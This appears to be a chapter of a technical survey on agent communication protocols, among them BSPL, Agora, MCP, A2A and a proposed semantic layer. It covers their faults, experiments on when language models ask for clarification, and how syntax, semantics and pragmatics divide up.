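An agent can send a message only if it already has a value for every `in` parameter and does not yet have one for any `out` parameter. Sending the message gives the `out` parameters their values. A `nil` parameter must have no value when the agent sends the message. The `key` identifies the purchase, and each parameter has only one value within a purchase.

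A can always send the request, since the request needs no earlier information. A then has an ID and an item, so it may pay at any time. S may ship as soon as it has the ID and the item, which it usually gets from the request but can also get from the payment if that arrives first. If each sending and each arrival counts as a separate event, the events of a complete purchase can occur in twelve different orders, none of which the designer wrote down. A conventional protocol would probably have fixed one or two.

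Designers can combine protocols by naming one inside another. Singh treats a single message as the smallest protocol, so a protocol can include messages and other protocols in the same way. For example, his protocol for placing an order includes one in which the buyer asks for a quote and receives it. The buyer then sends a message accepting or rejecting the quote. Both messages produce a parameter called `rID`, which can have only one value, so the buyer can't send both.

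BSPL can express the robots' ten conversations without tests. `inform` could produce a parameter `report`, and `assert` could require it, so the persuasion can't begin if A declines to answer. Likewise, B's acceptance of the claim could produce a parameter that B's offer requires. The designer would have to make every ending, including A's refusal, produce the same parameter, say `outcome`, because a conversation is complete only when every parameter in the protocol's heading has a value. The rule that each parameter has a single value would limit the robots to one counteroffer. To allow more rounds, each round would need its own key.

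A tool called Kiko connects such a protocol to an agent's program. It records the messages the agent has sent and received, and gives the agent a list of forms, which are partly filled messages that the agent may now complete. If A has requested bolts and washers but paid only for the bolts, the list contains a blank request and a payment form for the washers. The programmer writes the agent's strategy as code that selects forms and fills them in. For example, the code may pay only for goods that have arrived.

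In BSPL, designers form the protocols. Agents have a great deal of freedom in ordering their messages, but they do not build new protocols from a repertoire.

### Protocols that language models write

Agents built on language models can settle most things in English without a protocol, but a model then has to read and write every message, which costs money. Samuele Marro and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, propose a system called Agora in which agents write their own protocols for exchanges that they repeat often:

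1. Two agents begin in English, using their models for each message.
2. If the same kind of request keeps coming up, the agents negotiate a protocol document, a text that describes the messages and their format.
3. Each agent's model writes a routine, a short program that handles such messages without the model.
4. Later messages include a hash of the document, a short code calculated from its text, so that the receiver knows which protocol to use.
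5. If a routine fails, the agent turns to its model again.

In a test with 100 agents and 1,000 queries, the calls to language models cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with English alone. The difference grew during the test as routines handled more of the traffic. The saving depends on questions being repeated, since writing a document and a routine for a question B asks only once is a waste. The prices are from 2024, but a similar saving should remain as long as running a short program is cheaper than calling a model.

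Agora comes closer than the other methods to what Werner describes. An agent's documents and routines form a repertoire that grows as the agent works, and nobody has to supply the first fragments. But Agora offers less assurance that what the agents write will work, since a language model can overlook a missing case.

### What can go wrong, and how to check for it

A combination of protocols may fail even if each part works. Miller and McBurney (2008), in *On Illegal Composition of First-Class Agent Interaction Protocols*, call a protocol illegal if it can fail during execution through no fault of the participants, and examine when legal protocols combine into an illegal one. Suppose the robots put the persuasion after the query without a test, and the precondition of `assert` is that A has reported a loose panel. If A declines to answer, which the query allows, neither robot has a legal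 move and the conversation deadlocks. Miller and McBurney list proof obligations, which are statements about a combination that show it is legal if all of them are proved.

Bonzon hopes that sub-dialogues will make it easier to diagnose deadlocks and recover from them, but his own example can deadlock. If the host is free only at 13 and 15, and the invitee only at 14 and 16, the second cycle reaches 16 and the host has no later slot to offer. The dialogue has a branch for two equal times and a branch for two different times, but none for when a participant has no time left to offer, so someone has to notice the missing case and add a branch for it.

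Chopra and colleagues describe Tango, a tool that searches BSPL protocols for such faults. It checks whether a protocol is live, meaning that every conversation can reach completion, and safe, meaning that no parameter can receive two values. Tango avoids much of the work by treating conversations that differ only in irrelevant ways as one. For Flexible Purchase, it reduces the twelve complete orders to one and finishes each check in about a millisecond.

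They then change one word, so that `Shipment` produces `paid` instead of `status`. Tango finds two faults. The protocol is not live, because no message produces `status` any more. It is also unsafe, because A can pay while S is shipping, and both then give `paid` a value. For each fault, Tango prints a sequence of messages that leads to it.

A protocol can pass both checks and still leave the agents with commitments they can't meet. *Compositional Correctness in Multiagent Interactions* (Christie, Chopra and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a purchase with two methods of payment, bank transfer and credit card. Each is a small protocol in which the buyer offers to pay that way, the seller accepts, and the buyer pays. Nothing prevents the buyer from making both offers or the seller from accepting both. But paying by card gives `payment` a value, so the transfer can then never be completed.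 The purchase as a whole can still finish, so it is live. But if the buyer committed itself to the transfer when the seller accepted, it can never meet that commitment.

Christie and colleagues therefore add a requirement of atomicity and provide a procedure that decides whether a BSPL protocol meets it. Roughly, if the agents start any part of a protocol, they must be able to finish it, and finishing a part must leave them able to finish the whole. A designer can repair the purchase by making the buyer choose one method at the start, adding a message that cancels the other, or letting the buyer split the payment.

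Commitments can also clash when one dialogue is embedded in another. Suppose A offers B the charging station at noon. Before B replies, the robots embed a dialogue about the day's schedule, in which A promises to leave the station free at noon for a delivery. McBurney and Parsons point out that the inner dialogue's commitments may take priority over the outer one's, or the reverse. The framework permits either rule, so the robots have to agree on one before they embed a dialogue.

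It is harder to establish whether a combination of dialogues ever ends. For a single persuasion, McBurney and Parsons reduce the question to whether the disputed statement enters all participants' commitment stores after a finite number of rounds. They leave open which conditions would guarantee this. The control layer adds to the difficulty because agents can always propose another dialogue or discuss whether to have one. But an agent may leave early, for example when it is bargaining with several sellers and reaches agreement with one.

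Under Singh's simpler rule, a BSPL protocol is complete once all the parameters in its heading have values. He rejects waiting until no commitments are outstanding, since a negotiation may be meant to create them. The designer therefore has to choose the heading's parameters carefully. If the designer leaves `rID` out of the heading of the order protocol, the order is complete as soon as the seller has sent a quote, before the buyer has replied to it.

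This rule determines when agents have finished, but can't make them continue. If S has shipped the bolts and no payment arrives, S can't tell whether the payment got lost or A never sent it. Automatic retransmission by the network would help only if A had sent it. With Mandrake, another tool from Chopra and colleagues, S can remind A of the shipment once a day until A pays or S has sent five reminders. A reminder repeats information that A may already have, so in BSPL it does no harm. Chopra and Singh (2007) point out that in systems where agents have to follow a protocol exactly, a reminder that the protocol does not mention is illegal and may cause the whole transaction to fail.

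Agents may also have different versions of a protocol. If B's version allows a counteroffer and A's does not, A will interpret B's first counteroffer as an error. LCC avoids this problem by sending the remaining protocol with every message, but this makes messages longer and requires agents to trust the sender. Agora uses a hash of the protocol document, which changes if even one letter of the document does. CBCL's dialects have a comparable safeguard for vocabulary.

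Comparing hashes is a strict test, though, because any difference in the text changes the hash. McBurney and colleagues ask how to tell whether two protocols that look different really are different. If A's document lists "accept" before "reject" and B's lists them the other way round, the hashes would not match, even though the robots could hold the same ten conversations with either document. The robots would then have to fall back on English or agree on one of the documents.

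The opposite error, in which the hashes match but the meanings differ, is more serious. If the document allows A to offer "an hour at noon", A's model may write a routine that reserves the station from twelve to one, while B's model writes one for half past eleven to half past twelve. Both routines accept the message, so the robots discover the difference only when B arrives half an hour early.

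## Do today's protocols and language-model agents cover all four layers?

Developers have proposed many protocols for language-model agents since 2024. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two have gained the most traction. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. Neither requires agents to share an ontology or to reason in a logic of belief. Both leave much of the communication to the language model at each end, which can read English. Whether agents meet Werner's four requirements therefore depends on what the protocols specify and on how well the models supply the rest.

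### What MCP fixes in a tool call

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and the current version is dated 28 July 2026. In announcing it, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. A server offers tools, and a client calls them on behalf of a language model. If the computer in the store offered a tool for fetching bolts, robot A could call it like this (a real request also carries some metadata):

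    {"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
     "params": {"name": "fetch_bolt",
                "arguments": {"panel": 7}}}

The `method` field marks the message as a tool call, and the server's reply repeats the `id`, much as a reply in KQML repeats a tag. For each tool, the server publishes a name, a description in English and a schema listing the arguments and their types. The server has to validate every call, so if the schema requires a panel number and A leaves it out, the call fails at once.

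Schemas are much weaker on semantics. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, gives the example of a weather tool whose result must contain a temperature. The schema requires a number, but the unit appears only in an accompanying note, "Temperature in celsius". The sample result is 22.5. A server that worked in Fahrenheit would return 72.5 for the same weather, and its result would still pass the schema check. A language model that reads the note might suspect that 72.5 is too hot, but it would have no such clue if a bolt size of 8 were in the wrong unit.

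MCP needs no performatives for its main exchange, since a call is always a request to the server and a result is always a report back. But the text inside a result can have any force. If the store's result includes "Sweep the yard next", A's model has to interpret it as either information about the store's plans or an order to A. The specification requires servers to sanitize their output, but this helps only if the server is trustworthy and does it properly.

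A server can also ask for missing information. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project added this feature, called elicitation, in June 2025, and the 2026 version changed how it works. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server answers the call with a question. If the store has two sizes of bolt, A might receive:

    {"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {
      "resultType": "input_required",
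      "inputRequests": {"bolt_size": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {"mode": "form",
          "message": "Which size, 8 mm or 10 mm?",
          "requestedSchema": {"type": "object",
            "properties": {"size": {"type": "string"}},
            "required": ["size"]}}}},
      "requestState": "x7Qp..."}}

A gets the answer from its user or another source, then repeats the whole call with a new `id`, the answer, and an exact copy of `requestState`. The server can use `requestState` to store whatever it needs to continue, so it doesn't have to remember the first call. This removes one of the robots' original problems, that A might not connect a question about bolts with its own earlier request.

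It does not remove the other difficulty, that nothing makes A reply. Under the specification, servers must not assume that a client will answer or try again. A server may keep asking until it has everything it needs, and these rules don't limit the number of rounds. Only the server can ask questions, and only in reply to three kinds of request from a client that has declared it can handle such questions. If A doesn't understand the server's result, it has to find a tool that will explain it.

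The July version also removed sessions. To connect several calls, a server now has to return an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the language model has to include in each later call. The Model Context Protocol project found that this works better than session data hidden from the model. But the model now has to keep track of the conversation. If it confuses two baskets that belong to the same user, every call is still valid, but the goods end up in the wrong basket.

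### What A2A fixes in a message and a task

Google released A2A in April 2025. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that version 1.0 became final in March 2026. That August, the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. A2A assumes that agents are opaque to each other, so agent A can't see agent B's tools, memory or plans. A can see B's Agent Card, a public file that lists B's skills, describes them in English and explains how to reach B.

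The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every message to have an identifier, a role and at least one part, which may be text, a file or structured data. The role shows only whether the client or the agent doing the work sent the message. A2A messages have no performative, although KQML and FIPA's language require one in every message.

Suppose A sends B the text "Panel 7 is loose". In FIPA's language, A would have to label this with a performative such as `inform`. In A2A, B may reply with a message thanking A, or it may open a task and start repairing the panel. The protocol allows both replies, so B's language model has to infer whether the text was a report or a request. A2A lets agents declare extensions and attach extra data to a message, so a community could add performatives, but it would first have to agree on them.

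A2A is much more specific about tasks. A task has an identifier and a status, and the status can take nine values:

- `submitted` and `working` mean that the agent has acknowledged the task or is carrying it out.
- `input-required` and `auth-required` mean that it has paused until the client supplies information or proves its authority.
- `completed`, `failed`, `canceled` and `rejected` end the task for good.
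- `unspecified` covers a state that nobody can determine.

B can therefore pause the task to ask the size of the bolt, and A answers in a message with the same task identifier. B may also ask before it opens a task. A separate context identifier groups several tasks and messages into one conversation.

Much of this does the work of a dialogue protocol, even though the messages have no performatives. The robots' usual moves compare as follows:

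| Move | In A2A 1.0 | In MCP, version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A requests a bolt | A message, usually in English | A call to a named tool |
| The other side agrees | No separate move, but the task becomes `submitted` or `working` | No separate move |
| It refuses | The task becomes `rejected` | The result reports an error |
| It asks which size | A message before the task, or `input-required` | `input_required` |
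| It reports success | The task becomes `completed` | A complete result |
| A confirms that the bolt fits | No move within the same task | Only if the server offers a tool for this |

The last row matters because Smith and Cohen argue that the requester normally has the last word. B may believe it has brought the right bolt when it has not. In A2A, B alone marks the task as completed, and A then gets an error if it sends another message to that task. To complain, A has to open a new task that refers to the old one, which remains on record as a success.

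Agreement is missing for a different reason. In A2A, an agent may reject a task at the start or later, when it finds that it "can't or won't proceed". The status `working` therefore lets A follow B's progress but not hold B to finishing the task. FIPA's `agree` doesn't bind B either. Messages and tasks have no deadline field, so A and B would have to put a deadline in the text or in extra data they define themselves.

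The specification is also unclear about when a client should expect a reply. One passage requires the send-message operation to return immediately, but another makes it wait by default until the task has ended or needs input. Ghumare describes waiting as the default and warns that long jobs can time out as a result. A programmer who read only the first passage might write a client that treats ten minutes without a reply as a sign that B has broken down, when B is still working.

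### Eighteen protocols on nine dimensions

*Beyond Message Passing*, the April 2026 survey that recommended explicit units and identifiers, covers 18 protocols, including MCP and A2A. It divides communication into three layers, each with three dimensions. The communication layer delivers messages and covers transport, streaming and security. The syntactic layer covers schemas, lifecycles and errors. The semantic layer, where agents should reach a shared understanding, covers clarification, context and verification.

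For each dimension, a protocol gets a tick for explicit support, a triangle for support that is partial or depends on the implementation, and a cross for little or none. The marks come mainly from official specifications and publicly stated design goals. *Beyond Message Passing* calls the result an interpretive summary and warns against reading it as a ranking. Its marks for five of the protocols are:

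| Protocol | Transport, streaming, security | Schema, lifecycle, errors | Clarification | Context | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Yes, yes, partial | Yes, partial, yes | No | No | No |
| A2A | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Agora | Yes, partial, yes | Yes, partial, partial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PXP | Yes, no, partial | Yes, yes, yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| agents.json | Yes, no, yes | Yes, no, partial | No | Partial | No |

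The survey's main finding is that support is thin in the last three columns. Its only examples of relatively explicit support there are A2A, Agora (in which agents write their own protocols) and PXP. Its running example is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask which Springfield, but most protocols deliver the instruction perfectly and have no mechanism for asking.

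Some of the individual marks are doubtful. MCP gets a cross for clarification, although elicitation had been in its specification for ten months when the survey appeared. A low mark is defensible, because elicitation was meant to collect missing details from a user, not to help two agents agree on a meaning. But an MCP server for flights can prompt the user with "Which Springfield?", which is the survey's own test, so a triangle would be fairer. The format agents.json, which describes web services to agents, gets a tick for transport, although the survey's text explains that it defines no transport channel. CrowdES gets nine crosses, so it is hard to see why it counts as a communication protocol. The survey also equates its three layers with those in A2A's specification, but A2A's are a data model, a set of operations, and rules for carrying them over particular kinds of connection.

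These errors don't overturn the general finding, but they make the exact marks a poor basis for choosing a protocol. The names of the layers need care as well, since the survey's "semantic layer" is much wider than semantics in Werner's sense:

| Subject | Where the survey puts it | Where it belongs in Werner's division |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and security | Communication | Outside the four requirements |
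| Message formats and schemas | Syntactic | Syntax |
| Task lifecycles and replies to errors | Syntactic | Dialogue competence |
| Shared vocabularies, units and identifiers | Semantic | Semantics |
| What a request is supposed to achieve | Semantic | Mostly pragmatics |
| Clarification and repair | Semantic | Dialogue competence |
| Shared context | Semantic | Partly semantics, partly dialogue competence |
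| Verification of results | Semantic | Outside the four, and closer to checking commitments |

A2A's rules on when a task may pause, continue or end govern who may send what and when. The survey counts them as syntax and finds them well developed. Under Werner's division they belong to dialogue competence, so protocols have made more progress there than the survey's summary suggests. Pragmatics looks worse under this division, because none of the nine dimensions covers whether a message is marked as a report, a request or an offer.

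A2A's context identifier lets B recognise that two messages belong to the same conversation, but it does not establish that A and B have the same understanding of what they said. If A writes "the other panel", both robots can retrieve the right conversation and still take the phrase to mean different panels.

### Negotiating a shared context before the task

In *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues at Cisco (2025) propose filling the gap with a separate layer. Network engineers describe communication as a stack of numbered layers, from the physical cable at layer 1 to applications at layer 7. The paper proposes adding two more.

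Layer 8, the communication layer, would standardise the message wrapper, a list of performatives such as REQUEST, AGREE, REFUSE and PROPOSE, and patterns such as a request followed by a reply. The proposal describes this layer as largely available already in MCP, A2A and similar protocols. This overstates the protocols' support for performatives. The proposal's sample message, labelled "A2A/1.0", has a field for the performative, but A2A 1.0 has no such field.

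Layer 9, the semantic layer, is the new part. Before starting on a task, two agents choose a shared context, a machine-readable definition of the concepts and parameters in some area, such as travel or supply chains:

1. A lists the contexts that it supports.
2. B selects one that it supports too.
3. A locks the choice, and from then on the layer checks the content of each message against the definition.

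Suppose the agents have locked a travel context in which booking a flight requires an origin, a destination and a date. A's model produces the sentence "I need a flight to New York for next Tuesday from LAX." The layer fills in LAX as the origin and turns "next Tuesday" into a date. It needs an airport code for the destination, but New York has several airports, so it sends a formal query to find out which one A means.

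Layer 9 improves on the ontology field in FIPA's messages because the agents find out at the start whether they share a definition, and the software then enforces it. But the handshake, like the vote on definitions that Reed and colleagues proposed, only lets them choose among contexts that both already support.

A schema can also hide an ambiguity. Fleming and colleagues note that an agent may misread "next Tuesday", since some people use it for the Tuesday after the coming one. But in their worked example, the layer converts the phrase to 4 November 2025 without asking which Tuesday is meant. The date passes the check because the schema requires only a single valid date. The layer does ask about New York, because there the schema requires something more specific than the sentence provides.

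### How often do models ask?

A later version of the proposal includes an experiment with two language models of 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much weaker Gemma 4, which also provides some evidence on how models behave without the new layer. Fleming and colleagues compared three methods. In Guess, the model had to answer at once. In Clarify, it could first ask a question in ordinary language. In the third method, a simplified layer 9, the model marked each field of a schema as settled, ambiguous or missing, and the software sent a query for every field that was not settled. A program that knew the right interpretation answered all questions.

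The first set of requests consisted of 2,002 general-knowledge questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The second consisted of 330 flight bookings from recorded dialogues. In 57 of these the choice of airline was still open. The share of ambiguous requests that each method got right was:

| Ambiguous requests | Model | Guess | Clarify | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 44% | 52% |
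| General questions | Gemma 4 | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flight bookings | Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flight bookings | Gemma 4 | 16% | 75% | 88% |

Fleming and colleagues stress the new layer's gain of 13 to 72 percentage points over guessing, which is a weak baseline because the guessing agent may not ask anything. The gain over agents that could ask in plain language was only 5 to 13 points. For Sonnet's flight bookings, the 5-point gain amounts to about three of 57 requests, from a single run without a significance test.

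The number of calls to the model is more revealing, because asking for clarification takes at least one extra call. With Clarify, Sonnet averaged 1.10 calls for each ambiguous general question, so it asked for clarification on at most one in ten, although it got more than half of them wrong. Gemma asked for clarification on at most 31% of the ambiguous questions and at most 24% of the clear ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. With the flight bookings, Sonnet averaged 2.93 calls when no airline was specified. A missing airline is an obvious gap, but a model may treat an ambiguous question as complete if it identifies only one reading.

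This looks like a weakness in strategy more than in language. Sonnet can evidently phrase a question, and someone was available to answer it, but the model often failed to recognize that it needed to ask. A field such as MCP's `input_required` cannot fix this, because a server uses it only after it has detected that something is missing.

The schema did supply it, but in a way that would be hard to repeat. With the general questions, the layer-9 method used exactly two calls for every ambiguous question and one for every clear question, so it never misjudged which was which. The schema contained a list of the possible readings, which seems to have come from the people who annotated the questions, and this practically revealed whether a question was ambiguous. When Fleming and colleagues removed the list, the model asked about every question, clear or not. Its accuracy on a sample of the ambiguous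 ones fell from 51% to 35%, barely above the 33% for guessing. Nobody has such a list for questions in general, though a store does have a list of its bolts.

Removing the list made no difference for the flight bookings, where accuracy stayed at 72%. Fleming and colleagues conclude that a model needs no special knowledge to notice that a booking doesn't mention an airline, and that following a fixed procedure of checking each field was enough. This is plausible, and it would make the method easy to adopt, since even a short checklist might provide most of the benefit.

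Sonnet's accuracy also rose on flight bookings that were *not* ambiguous, from 23% with Guess to 66% with the layer. This is harder to explain, because these requests left no choice of airline to resolve. Perhaps the checklist made the model read the request more carefully, or the model marked fields as missing and received the right values from the program that answered questions. In the second case, part of the advantage came from a partner that always had the answer, which few agents have.

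### Who keeps track of the conversation?

A model also has to follow a conversation over many turns, or some other part of the system has to do it. Predoaia and colleagues, at the University of York, built the same group of agents once with MCP and once with A2A to see which tasks the protocol handles and which the programmer has to. The agents turn a description in English into a formal model of a subject area, for instance of a library with its books and borrowers:

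1. A solution agent reads the description and writes the model in a formal language.
2. A syntactic supervisor runs a parser over the result and reports any errors.
3. If there are none, a semantic supervisor, which is a language model, compares the result with the description and reports what is wrong or missing.
4. A collaboration agent passes any criticism back to the solution agent, and the cycle starts again. It ends when both supervisors are satisfied or the agents have used up a fixed number of attempts.

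MCP could support this exchange and was simpler to work with, but the programmers had to write code to keep the state of the conversation and manage each task from beginning to end. A2A provided both, but made the program substantially more complicated. Predoaia and colleagues present these as observations from one small project and don't claim that either protocol is better in general. A version of MCP released in the same month as the study abolished sessions, which moves still more of this work to the programmer or the model.

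For both protocols, the programmers decided the rest of the dialogue in advance: who speaks to whom, in which order, and after how many attempts the agents give up. This prevents two agents from correcting each other indefinitely, a common worry about language-model agents, but only because the agents don't decide when to stop. The agents contribute knowledge of English and of the formal language, while the dialogue competence is in a fourteen-line loop of code.

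The loop itself has a subtle flaw. According to the text, the semantic supervisor receives the original description, but in the printed algorithm the collaboration agent rewrites the description after each rejection to include the criticism, and the supervisor receives the rewritten version. Suppose the user wanted to limit each borrower to five books, and the rewrite drops this condition. The solution agent then omits the limit, the supervisor finds that the result matches the rewritten description, and the agents report success. Every message was well formed, and under A2A the task would end as `completed`. The supervisor would need the user's original words to catch the error. The collaboration agent could easily keep them, but neither protocol requires it to.

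### Does natural language make the layers unnecessary?

An optimist can argue that a good language model covers all four layers. It has learned the grammar and vocabulary of English, it can usually tell a request from a report, and it has learned the conventions of answering questions and asking when something is unclear. FIPA warned that agents without ready-made protocols would need to be very capable, and models now have much of that capability. In the tangram game described earlier, pairs of GPT-5 agents usually succeeded without a fixed vocabulary for the shapes. For the flight bookings, being allowed to ask in plain language gave Sonnet 67 of the 72 points it gained with a schema and a formal query.

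MCP already relies on this ability. Its specification distinguishes errors in a message's format from errors that a model can correct, and recommends passing the second kind to the model in words. In one example, the model is told that the departure date must be in the future and is given today's date, so it can correct the date and try again. In an older system, a programmer would have had to foresee this case and give it an error code.

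*Beyond Message Passing* defends the pessimistic view that the gaps have only moved. If a protocol has no mechanism for agreeing on meanings, developers put one into their prompts, adapters and coordination code. This works in the short term, but it adds hidden complexity and makes agents from different developers less compatible.

For example, the prompts of two robots from different firms could contain the two different readings of silence that Smith and colleagues found in KAoS. A2A keeps an agent's instructions private by design, so neither robot could look up the other's rule. They could discuss it in advance, but each would first have to realise that the other's rule might differ.

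The two views are compatible because a better model would help with only some of the problems. It would presumably recognise more requests as requests, notice more ambiguities, and remember more of a long conversation. Sonnet, a model from February 2026, tended not to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and a later model may well do better. But a better model still could not deduce what another firm has decided silence means, or whether "working" counts as a promise.

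This suggests adding a fairly small amount to English instead of creating a complete artificial language. Each message could name its act, so that B knows whether "Panel 7 is loose" is a report or a request. Requests could have a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. A task could stay open until the agent that asked for it has accepted the result. A2A's extensions and extra data could hold the first two. The third would need a change to the protocol, or a convention that B pauses the task until A approves the result and only then marks it as completed.

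Even then, B could still pick up an 8 mm bolt without noticing the 10 mm bolts beside it. Fleming and colleagues' semantic layer would prompt B to ask which size is needed, if someone has listed size as something a bolt request must specify. When nobody has described a request in advance, B has to notice the ambiguity itself.

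## Are the layers really separate?

A robot that asks which size of bolt to bring is using conversation to settle a question of meaning. *Beyond Message Passing* therefore places clarification in its semantic layer, whereas in Werner's division it belongs to dialogue competence. Such disagreements may only be about labels, or they may indicate that the layers have no clear borders.

### Four ways of drawing the lines

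The table compares four schemes. Morris never wrote about software agents, and neither he nor Werner discusses every item, so some entries apply their definitions to cases they did not mention.

| Item | Morris | Werner | McBurney and Parsons | *Beyond Message Passing* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which messages are well formed | Syntax | Syntax | Syntax | Syntactic |
| What the words refer to | Semantics | Semantics | Semantics | Semantic |
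| What the speaker intends | Pragmatics | Pragmatics | Pragmatics | Semantic |
| Which message may follow which | Syntax, as a relation between signs | Dialogue competence | Syntax | Syntactic |
| What a message commits its sender to | Pragmatics | Pragmatics and dialogue competence | Syntax | Semantic |
| Clarification | Pragmatics | Dialogue competence | Syntax, as far as the dialogue's rules cover it | Semantic |

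The four schemes agree only on the first two rows. Morris's pragmatics is the widest category. Gu (2019) points out in *Morris' Lost Pragmatics* that it covered the psychology, biology and sociology of sign use, in animals as well as people, and that later linguists narrowed it.

Commitment rules are the oddest of the rules classed as syntax. If A asserts that panel 7 is loose, a rule may oblige A to justify the claim when B challenges it. McBurney and Parsons concede that such an obligation could count as part of the assertion's meaning. They still class commitment rules as syntax because commitments often determine which message may come next.

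Researchers also differ on whether intentions belong to semantics or pragmatics. McBurney and Parsons treat the desires and intentions of speakers as the main subject of pragmatics, but FIPA's "semantics" for `inform` consists of conditions on beliefs and intentions. Agerri (2006), in *Motivational Attitudes and Norms in a unified Agent Communication Language*, keeps FIPA's usage. He assigns the definitions of speech acts to semantics, and protocols, policies and norms of conversation to pragmatics. His semantics therefore covers much of what Werner calls pragmatics, and his pragmatics covers much of what Werner calls dialogue competence.

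Agerri expected this redistribution to remove some of the field's main problems. New labels can't do that, but he also complained, more substantially, that most existing protocols fixed the order of speech acts and ignored the context. The labels do matter in agreements. If two firms promise to support "the same semantics", one may program conditions on beliefs while the other programs units of measurement and clarifying questions.

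### Sentences that cross the lines

The layers could be distinct even if the border between them is disputed, so the table alone doesn't show that they are inseparable. McBurney and Parsons's pair of sentences about washing a car is a better test. The command and the promise have the same form but differ in who has to wash the car and who can revoke the command or promise. McBurney and Parsons conclude that the form remains ambiguous without an interpretation.

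A designer can move part of this information into the form. In the robots' notation, the messages could be:

    command(A, B, wash(B, car))
    promise(A, B, wash(A, car))

The content now shows who has to wash the car, but not who can revoke the act. To show that, the designer would need to add another field or attach a rule to each performative. Agents need both pieces of information, but the designer can choose which layer supplies them.

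In *Action coordination and learning in dialogue*, Eshghi, Howes and Gregoromichelaki object more fundamentally to the standard strategy of treating syntax, semantics and pragmatics as self-contained modules, each with its own vocabulary. One of their examples is a recorded chemistry lesson in which a tutor wants a student to name platinum as a catalyst. The tutor tries "Pla", then "a duck billed". The student says "platypus" and, after one more hint, "platinum".

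The tutor used "A duck billed" to get the student to say "platypus", which begins with the same sound as the answer. The phrase is not a complete sentence, and the animal has nothing to do with catalysts. A program that had to parse a complete sentence before working out what it described, and then what the speaker wanted, would have failed at the first step.

In another of their examples, one speaker gets as far as "I'm pretty sure that the" and the other puts in "programmed visits?" These two words complete the first speaker's phrase and also ask whether the completion is right. Eshghi and colleagues explain such exchanges with Dynamic Syntax, a theory in which a grammar consists of actions with conditions attached. Applied to the robots, it works roughly like this:

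1. A says "Bring the". Both robots build the same partial structure, which has a gap where a description of an object should go. A pointer marks the gap.
2. Any word that fits the gap is now a possible next action, whichever robot says it.
3. B says "long bolt?" This fills the gap, and B's tone makes it a question.
4. A says "yes" and the structure is complete, or A says "no, the short one" and the robots go back to the gap.

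Clarification is thus part of the grammar, not a separate stage that deals with misunderstandings afterwards. This is a convincing account of human conversation. But the theory still has two components, one for how structures grow and another, called Type Theory with Records, for the concepts they contain. The components advance together with every word, so Eshghi and colleagues have connected the modules but kept some distinction between them.

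Designers of formal agent languages mostly avoid the problem by forbidding incomplete messages. A KQML message without its last bracket is an error, and no other agent may finish it. MCP comes slightly closer to conversation, since a server can ask a client for information missing from a call. The two then complete one request together, although each message is whole.

Eshghi and colleagues were wrong to think that progress with large neural networks had stagnated and that more data would not help, as later language models have shown. But the same models support their main argument by holding conversations without separate modules for grammar, meaning and use. An agent can therefore meet several of Werner's requirements with a single mechanism.

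### What separation is good for

Separate layers can still be useful in a specification, even if the agents that follow it have no such layers. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) gives the usual reason for precise protocols, which is that they let different, independently built systems communicate reliably.

Separation also saves work. If any of three content languages can be used with any of four dialogue protocols, designers need to write only seven parts to get twelve combinations, rather than designing each combination separately. They can also replace one content language without changing the protocols. The saving shrinks if one layer depends on another, as when FIPA's `request` requires some knowledge of a particular content language.

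Layers also help to locate faults. Suppose B runs on a language model and never brings the bolt. Its owner can test each requirement in turn:

- **Syntax:** ask B who sent the message and what kind of act it was.
- **Semantics:** ask B to point to panel 7.
- **Pragmatics:** check whether B has added the errand to its list of jobs.
- **Dialogue competence:** send a request without a size and see whether B asks for it.

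One could instead judge B only by whether the bolt arrives. That is the result that matters in the end, but the owner can't tell from it what to change. The tests are not perfectly independent, though. B can point to panel 7 on request only if it responds properly to requests, so the test of semantics depends on pragmatics.

### Does each layer need the one below?

*Beyond Message Passing* presents its layers as a stack, in which each depends on the one below. This holds for a program with a strict parser, which rejects a malformed message before anything can interpret it.

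The layers are less separate for an agent that reads English. In "Fetch the bolt for the panel with the long thread", the grammar allows either the bolt or the panel to have the thread. The reader knows that bolts have threads and panels normally don't, so the meaning of the words helps determine the sentence's structure.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *Introduction to Semantics and Formalization of Logic*, nearly reverses the order. He starts from a complete act of communication, with a speaker, an expression and the thing the speaker refers to. An investigation belongs to pragmatics if it mentions the speaker, to semantics if it leaves out the speaker but keeps the thing referred to, and to syntax if it leaves out both.

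Carnap imagines a linguist studying an Inuit language that nobody has described before. The linguist must first observe that people habitually say "igloo" when they intend to refer to a house. The linguist can then state that "igloo" designates a house, which is semantics, and that it is a predicate, which is syntax. Carnap concludes that pragmatics is the basis of both semantics and syntax for a language already in use.

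In an invented language, by contrast, the designer can set a rule that a sign designates Chicago, and no fact about speakers can make that rule wrong. Carnap calls the study of such rules pure semantics and holds that it is independent of pragmatics.

An agent language falls under both descriptions. The site's ontology may stipulate that panel 1 is next to the door, whatever the robots do. But B's owner can find out whether `panel-7` has that meaning *for B* only by examining B or watching what it does. Carnap also restricts his account to declarative sentences, leaving out questions and imperatives, so it does not cover A's request for a bolt.

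### Communication without sentences

Agents can communicate without syntax, so syntax is not the foundation of everything else. A simple example is a group of robots that coordinate through marks in their environment. Suppose each robot drops a pebble in front of every panel it inspects and skips any panel that already has one. The robots can then divide up the inspection without sending a message.

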